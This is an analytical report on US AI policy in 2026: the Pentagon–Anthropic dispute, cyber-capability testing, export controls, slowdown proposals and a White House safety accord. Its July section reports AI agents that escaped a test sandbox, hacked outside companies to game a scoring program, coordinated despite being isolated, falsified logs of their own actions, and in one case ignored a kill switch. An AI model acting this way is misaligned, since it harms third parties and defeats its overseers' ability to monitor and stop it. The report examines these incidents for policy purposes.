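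At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter was much narrower than the announcement, because it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

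Anthropic told the court that Pentagon officials wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while they banned other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Who should set limits on military use

The Pentagon's supporters argue that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights, and that a company should have no veto. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. A commander who has planned an operation around an AI system cannot easily replace that system if the supplier objects halfway through.

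Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in either use Anthropic had prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the limits would have had little practical effect on the armed forces. Officials were defending the principle that a supplier may not impose such limits.

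Anthropic's best argument is that it knows what its product can safely do. A manufacturer that considers an engine unfit for a certain aircraft may refuse to sell it for that aircraft, and the air force can buy another engine. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to a competitor, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose one. The argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Amodei objected mainly to what the law allows. A chief executive has no special authority on that question, though he may still decline to take part.

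OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons remained in place. But Reason magazine reported that the contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and restricted autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. These terms protect people only as well as the underlying rules do. The department writes its own policy, so it could relax the restriction on autonomous weapons without asking OpenAI or Congress.

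Permanent limits would be better set by statute than by a company's terms or a department's policy. Competition may push a company to abandon its terms, and the department can change its policy at any time. A statute would bind every supplier and every secretary of war, and it would also address the complaint that one company was making policy. Until Congress passes one, a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, but it at least makes officials look for another supplier or argue their case in public.

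### Two designations and two verdicts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the other, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during the war with Iran (the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

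The two courts reached opposite conclusions in their final rulings.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the department act? | To punish criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
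| Result | Anthropic won, 27 August | The government won by 2 to 1, 25 September |

The disagreement about motive comes partly from the wording of the laws. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", read alongside the other terms, must also mean something malicious. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority disagreed, finding it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act did require malice.

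The judges also weighed the same evidence differently. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the appeals court treated as a sign that the model might refuse during a battle. Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals judges also relied on government evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms, whereas Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

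The disagreement about why the department acted does not come from the wording of the laws. Lin relied on officials' talk of Anthropic's "arrogance" and on a department memorandum that described its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials wrote the four-page memorandum after taking two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. However, Hegseth's ultimatum was about contract terms, and he would presumably have dropped it if Anthropic had signed, whatever Amodei had said to the newspapers. That supports the appeals court's view of why the dispute escalated, but it does not explain the ban on unrelated business, which did nothing to protect military software and is much easier to understand as punishment.

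Government lawyers also argued that a model is "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate it, Fortune (2026) reported. At the hearing in May, one appeals judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. People who worry about loss of control make the same observation. But it applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than the others. A model's unpredictability is also a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, which was one of the limits the department wanted to remove.

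Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported Anthropic, arguing that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the designation under the 2018 act remained in force.

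Despite the designation, Anthropic listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two limits in the court record.

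### Mythos and the return of testing

In April, during the legal dispute, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. The model gave the government a new reason to want Anthropic's help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, says these organisations reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software.

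Developers have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, so it mattered that UK AISI tested Mythos Preview independently, in two ways. In the first test, the model had to break into deliberately vulnerable programs and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

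Three successes in ten attempts is a rough measure, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But an attacker needs only one success, and at a rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). This calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The result is still alarming for the many organisations that are badly defended.

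The White House reacted quickly. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, the White House cyber office held two meetings with industry in a week and discussed having the Pentagon lead tests of models before federal, state or local governments used them. Officials also looked for ways around Trump's ban so that agencies could use Mythos. Many of the ideas resembled parts of Biden's revoked order.

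Mythos was probably not the only cause, since one of Axios' sources said work on the testing framework had begun before the model's release. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, also reports that models such as Mythos motivated officials to draft an order. Mythos had more influence than years of warnings about extinction, probably because officials could understand a break-in, an allied government had measured the model's ability to carry one out, and a single successful attack could embarrass them within months.

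In May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements are voluntary, like the older ones, and give CAISI no power to stop a release.

### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed the ceremony, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had urged him to reconsider. Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. Davis Wright Tremaine found that the only substantive change was to give the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90.

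The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They would also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

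Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under that part of the order. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, on the grounds that oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
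|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None |
| What the government receives | Companies' own test results and plans | Access to the model, if the developer agrees |
| Which models | Above a published amount of training computation | Above a classified level of hacking ability |
| Dangers tested | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying | Cyberattacks |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

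The new order improved on the old one by testing a model's abilities directly instead of guessing at them from its training computation, and by letting officials use a model, which teaches them more than reading its developer's report. However, it covered only one danger and dropped loss of control. Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that officials could also widen or narrow the threshold without telling the public.

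The main weakness of a voluntary scheme is that the least careful developer can stay out. A company that joins may also fall up to a month behind a rival that does not. Senator Josh Hawley responded by asking Congress to make testing compulsory, as his bill with Richard Blumenthal would. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

### The export directive of 12 June

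Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, his Commerce Department forced a released model off the market. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop customers from using its hacking abilities. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group of users. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

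Anthropic described the letter that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood from conversations with officials that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the method was narrow, that it had exposed only minor flaws already known to experts, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws. The US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before the launch.

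Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, but does not identify the statute. The Commerce Department's general authority over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its regulations let officials impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as they did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. The directive may have used that procedure, which would have let officials act quickly because the 2018 law exempts most export decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review.

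Export law applies inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rule exists because an engineer can memorise a design and take it abroad. The rule usually exempts permanent residents, but Anthropic said the directive covered any foreign national.

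It is less clear that using a model amounts to receiving its technology. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. The Commerce Department had previously advised that letting someone use software over the internet is not in itself an export of the software. Officials could have argued that an answer explaining how to attack a computer system is controlled technology, but then only certain answers would be dangerous, and a ban on all access would be much broader than necessary.

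Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not apply a rule based on nationality, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. An online account shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality. Many people also reach a model through an employer's software, so a check on Anthropic's direct customers would have missed them. If 10 million foreigners had been using Fable 5 and a hurried identity check had stopped 99% of them, 100,000 would still have had access, and each might have counted as a violation. Export law can penalise a company for honest mistakes, so a complete shutdown was the only safe way to comply that evening.

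The directive may also have made the problem harder to fix, because it barred foreign staff from using the models, and some of them presumably worked on the safeguards.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted an open process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that nobody can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so a rule of recalling any model with a narrow weakness would stop the whole industry from releasing new ones. This is a strong objection. The argument that other models could find the same flaws is weaker as a general principle. If each release only has to be no worse than the models already on sale, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any of them being a reason to stop.

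The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after sending it. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records the date but gives no reason. The department may have acted because safeguards had improved, because it had lowered its estimate of the danger, or because of a political settlement, and each reason would mean something very different for the next developer. The department appears never to have published the directive, the legal provision it relied on, its evidence or its reasons for ending the directive, so other companies cannot tell what would lead it to recall one of their models.

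### Risk, advantage or punishment

In the Pentagon dispute the state wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI, and in the export case it wanted to reduce other people's access. A government could reasonably want both, since governments routinely use weapons that they forbid others to buy. The advantage rationale would explain wanting both, but it doesn't completely fit either case.

Rivalry between countries explains part of the Pentagon dispute. Autonomous weapons matter mainly because rivals may build them, and a country with no enemies would lose little by accepting Anthropic's limit on them. But surveillance of Americans gives a government power over its own citizens and little advantage over China. The Pentagon said it did not want to conduct such surveillance anyway. It seems to have cared most about establishing that suppliers do not set conditions, which a government might want even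 if it had no rivals.

In that dispute, it was mostly Anthropic that argued from risk, and the danger it cited was the state itself. Amodei feared that governments would rely on weapons that nobody could yet make reliable, and that AI would let them watch everyone. The second fear resembles Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's warning about coups, because AI surveillance would need the cooperation of far fewer officials than human surveillance does. People who accept that AI is dangerous but distrust the government on these two points could consistently reject the premise that the state would do better than private developers.

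The export directive looks more like an attempt to prevent misuse, because officials apparently feared that people would use Fable 5 to break into computers. But a rule based on nationality is poorly suited to that purpose, since an American criminal could do as much harm with the model as a foreign one, and most foreign users were ordinary customers, many of them in allied countries. The rule also fits poorly with a strategy of staying ahead of China. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the former White House adviser Dean Ball contrasted the directive with the administration's willingness to sell China advanced chips. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought it would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home.

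The available law may explain the mismatch better than either rationale. No statute let officials recall a dangerous model, but export law let them act within hours, though only against foreigners. They may have used the directive as a safety recall, knowing that Anthropic would have to withdraw the models from everyone. The other common explanation is that the administration was still punishing Anthropic. Its hostility is well documented, and Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained available, could find the same flaws. But the administration was also talking to the company about using Mythos, and it ended the directive within three weeks. Neither explanation can be ruled out without the government's evidence.

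### Did the warnings invite state control?

Some people thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, told the company that if it described its product as a munition, a government would eventually believe it. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, and had then promoted Fable 5 partly by pointing to its safeguards. Once officials thought those safeguards had failed, the company's own statements were an argument for stopping the model.

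Sacks accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators, whereas Girnus thought the warnings would lead the state to restrict the company. Both could be right if Anthropic had planned for favourable rules and miscalculated. But the events of 2026 are poor evidence that a strategy of capture succeeded, since the government restricted Anthropic's models and left its competitors' alone.

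Some industry leaders went further and talked about nationalization. In March, Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said nationalization would follow if Silicon Valley took white-collar workers' jobs and also refused to help the military, according to Futurism. Elon Musk agreed. Altman said he had long thought it might be better for the government to build AGI, though he did not think this very likely on the current path. Karp's prediction was about public anger and military needs, so it would apply equally to a company that had never mentioned catastrophe.

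The Pentagon dispute supports Karp's version better than Girnus's, because Anthropic's refusal mattered much more than warnings about AI did. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act because Claude was useful and Anthropic had refused his terms. He made the threat six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and he did not claim that Claude was dangerous. OpenAI's leaders had also warned in 2023 that AI could cause extinction, but they accepted the Pentagon's terms and got a contract.

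The export directive gives the claim about warnings more support, though officials did not need Anthropic to tell them that the model could hack. UK AISI had measured what Mythos Preview could do, and CAISI was testing other companies' models. If a company had kept quiet, it would have delayed the government's reaction by a few months at most, and an attack on a hospital or a bank during those months would probably have led to much harsher controls. The government did not try to take ownership of Anthropic in either dispute.

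Warnings can be true even if they invite state control. The prospect of such control mostly changes what companies have an incentive to disclose. CAISI's agreements and the June order both depend on developers volunteering their most dangerous models for testing, and a developer that expects candour to lead to a recall has good reason to volunteer less.

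## July to December 2026: agent break-ins, the White House accord and calls for public ownership

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside companies' systems, although nobody had asked them to. Until then, American officials had mostly treated AI as a tool that people might misuse. Over the next five months, AI developers and their staff asked the government to help them slow down, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and writers argued about whether the state should own part of the industry.

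### The break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of their hacking ability.

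OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, two of them from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which had no known part in the attack.

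The test had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the program that would score them, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and occasionally succeeded on a small scale.

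The researchers had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The counts are therefore approximate, but OpenAI had little reason to let anyone exaggerate them.

Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

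### From misuse to loss of control

The June order and the export directive both addressed people who might use AI to attack computers. In July, nobody was using the agents that way. The agents were pursuing a goal that their own developer had given them, so safeguards that stop a model from obeying a malicious customer would not have helped.

The agents in the July attack met, to some degree, all three of Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control: ability, tendency and opportunity. But the attack did not meet their strict definition of loss of control, because it ended within days and did limited damage. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, reports another case in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and staff had to stop it by hand.

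One of the three investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. The attack could also be seen as an organisational accident. OpenAI had given agents that were capable hackers a hacking test with some impossible tasks, in an enclosure with a way out. On that view, better engineering would prevent most such incidents. But the agents' willingness to attack a company for a higher score would still be a problem, because no enclosure is perfect and customers run agents without one.

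The break-ins also showed that rules about releasing models start too late. Trump's June order and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both let a company use a model internally before its release. The July agents caused damage while their developer was testing them, which is what regulators usually want developers to do. To prevent such damage, a government would need rules for training and testing as well as release.

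### What staff and companies asked for

By 29 July, employees of the leading developers had published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the signatories argued that society might need to "buy time" to deal with new risks, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development.

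The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The 2023 pause letter had demanded an immediate stop without explaining how to verify it. The 2026 letter started with verification, which made it easier for governments to accept but also to postpone. Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested this might reflect the political situation. Officials had just made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

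Sam Altman also changed his position. He called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities, Axios reported.

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In June it had published a plan for governing frontier AI that would let an outside evaluator assess models but not block their deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that most of what the plan needed did not exist yet, including definitions of its thresholds and institutions to assess models, and that policymakers would have to create much of it.

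Dario Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those of July could do far more damage. He thought that within six to 12 months such agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

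He proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

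Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This step requires only one company to act and directly addresses the problem that outsiders learned about the July attack only afterwards. But evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may hesitate to embarrass it. METR acknowledges that it considered whether its report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions.

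The second step requires government involvement because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei said some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. The antitrust protection in the Defense Production Act might not cover an agreement to develop a product more slowly, since Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase production.

### How much time a lead can buy

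Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make models safer. But he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. These two aims limit what the democracies can do alone.

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and halve their speed while the Chinese developers maintain theirs. The American lead shrinks by half a month each month, so it lasts 18 months. At full speed, the Americans would have made the same progress in nine months, so slowing down gives them nine extra months for safety work.

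The time they gain does not depend on how sharply they slow down. If they continue at a fraction r of their old speed, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − r) months. Their progress in that time would have taken rL/(1 − r) months at full speed, so they gain exactly L months. Developers who refuse to be overtaken can therefore gain no more time than their lead. To gain two years, they would need a two-year lead, Chinese cooperation, or a way to slow China down.

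Amodei supports the last of these through tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment and better protection against theft. These measures could lengthen the lead but also make Chinese leaders less willing to take his third step. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The calculation may be too pessimistic, though, because followers learn from the leader's products and publications, so Chinese developers would have less to copy if American ones slowed down.

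Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the proposal, but Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is the advantage rationale, and it depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, which the July attack had put in doubt.

### When a regulator should block a release

In June, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) had already set out when a government should be able to stop a model. Its rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, but the financial test would exempt start-ups. This partly answers the complaint that safety rules protect large companies from new competitors.

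Covered developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. They would publish the results, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents to the government within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator to review their conclusions in public.

Anthropic offers several options for enforcement instead of a single scheme. In one, a government agency could act when it found any of these violations:

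- a developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court, forbid it from acting on its own estimate of the danger, and make it treat all developers alike. Under these limits, officials could not have sent the June export directive, which gave no details of the danger and applied to one company.

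The agency may not act on its own estimate, so if spies or police discovered a danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency could not use that knowledge unless it also found a procedural violation. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the evaluators, and Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist. It suggests licensing and rating evaluators, and assigning them to developers at random so that a company cannot choose the most lenient one.

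It is also unclear whether a developer would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. It caused no deaths or injuries, and nobody stole a model's weights. Agents did try to deceive their developer's monitoring, which might have made the attack reportable, but only if this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lower reporting threshold would give officials more warning and put little burden on companies, since a report does not stop anyone's work.

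In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. The bill was narrower than the framework in several ways.

| | Framework, June | Draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that justifies blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophe | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
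| Sources of danger | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Missing reports or poor evaluation | Can also lead to a ban on new deployments | Not enough to block a model |
| Who can block a model | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
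| State laws | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Overrides some of them |

The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay the evaluators who assess them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the competing bill in the House.

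The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle to blocking a model than the number of deaths. An evaluator might be able to show that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but nobody can yet predict when a model might escape control. A judge who demanded strong evidence of imminence might never block a model over that risk.

The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the part on state laws. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an opening proposal sets the terms of a negotiation, so a weak one suggests that Anthropic would settle for even less. The inference is reasonable, but the company may also have judged that a stronger bill had no chance of passing.

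In November, Amodei (2026) published principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei described them as a minimum and opposed any broad override of state laws.

Congress had other proposals too. In September Semafor reported that a bill by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz was the only one with a real chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", so by his description it was still about misuse. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence. On 5 November, two days after the congressional elections, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's draft as one of several competing proposals.

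### The accord of 29 September

The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general, not only to systems far more capable than humans.

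Companies that train and deploy frontier models promised four layers of control, as Mascellino describes them:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
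3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

The first layer covers more than Trump's June order did. It applies during training, and its wording about unintended access was clearly written in response to the break-ins. The external auditor has a narrower task than the evaluator in Anthropic's framework, who would also judge how dangerous the models are. An auditor can truthfully report that every control works as designed even when the design is inadequate.

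The companies also agreed in the accord to meet regularly to set safety standards. They said that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and promised to carry them out whether or not that happened. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

Banks have a similar structure, in which separate risk managers, auditors and a board committee oversee the staff who take risks. Jay Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission whom Trump soon put in charge of AI policy, pointed to the risk-management models of that agency and the Federal Reserve, according to Hindustan Times. But those regulators can inspect a bank or punish a company that misleads its investors. The accord includes similar internal checks but no outside regulator.

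The accord does more to inform directors than to change their incentives. Because of the judgment-proof problem, a company may reject a safety measure that would benefit society, and a board committee with perfect information would do the same if it considered only shareholders' losses. The accord would help most where managers had hidden a danger that also threatened the company.

As critics say, nobody can enforce the accord directly. Companies can also leave it, and it doesn't cover developers that never signed. But a public promise may have some legal force in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. These remedies would punish false statements about safety rather than dangerous models, so a company could avoid them by promising less.

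### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He said its purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The 2025 Action Plan had also put American leadership first.

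Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members, while David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

According to Hindustan Times, the charter requires the group to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. The group's report to Trump must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. One of the most important questions for the group is whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about break-ins, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards.

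The group adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. It commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". This put loss of control back on the official agenda after the June order had left it out. But the group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

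That week the leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael, the official who fought Anthropic over military contracts, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about such incidents. A developer may hesitate to send its most embarrassing information to an official who could use it in another dispute. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes, and an AI reporting system would probably need similar protections.

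On 3 December the task force met the six companies and announced dates for carrying out the accord, as CNA (2026) reported.

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for its internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards are in place, and the companies "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance |
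| 12 February 2027 | The task force's 120 days end |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors may begin work as much as a month before the companies must have minimum standards, so it is unclear what they will measure the controls against at first. The companies will also settle those standards before the task force has to report on what standards advanced models need.

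Democrats doubted that a task force could replace enforceable rules. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity, and Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Without that authority, the next president could abolish the group as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

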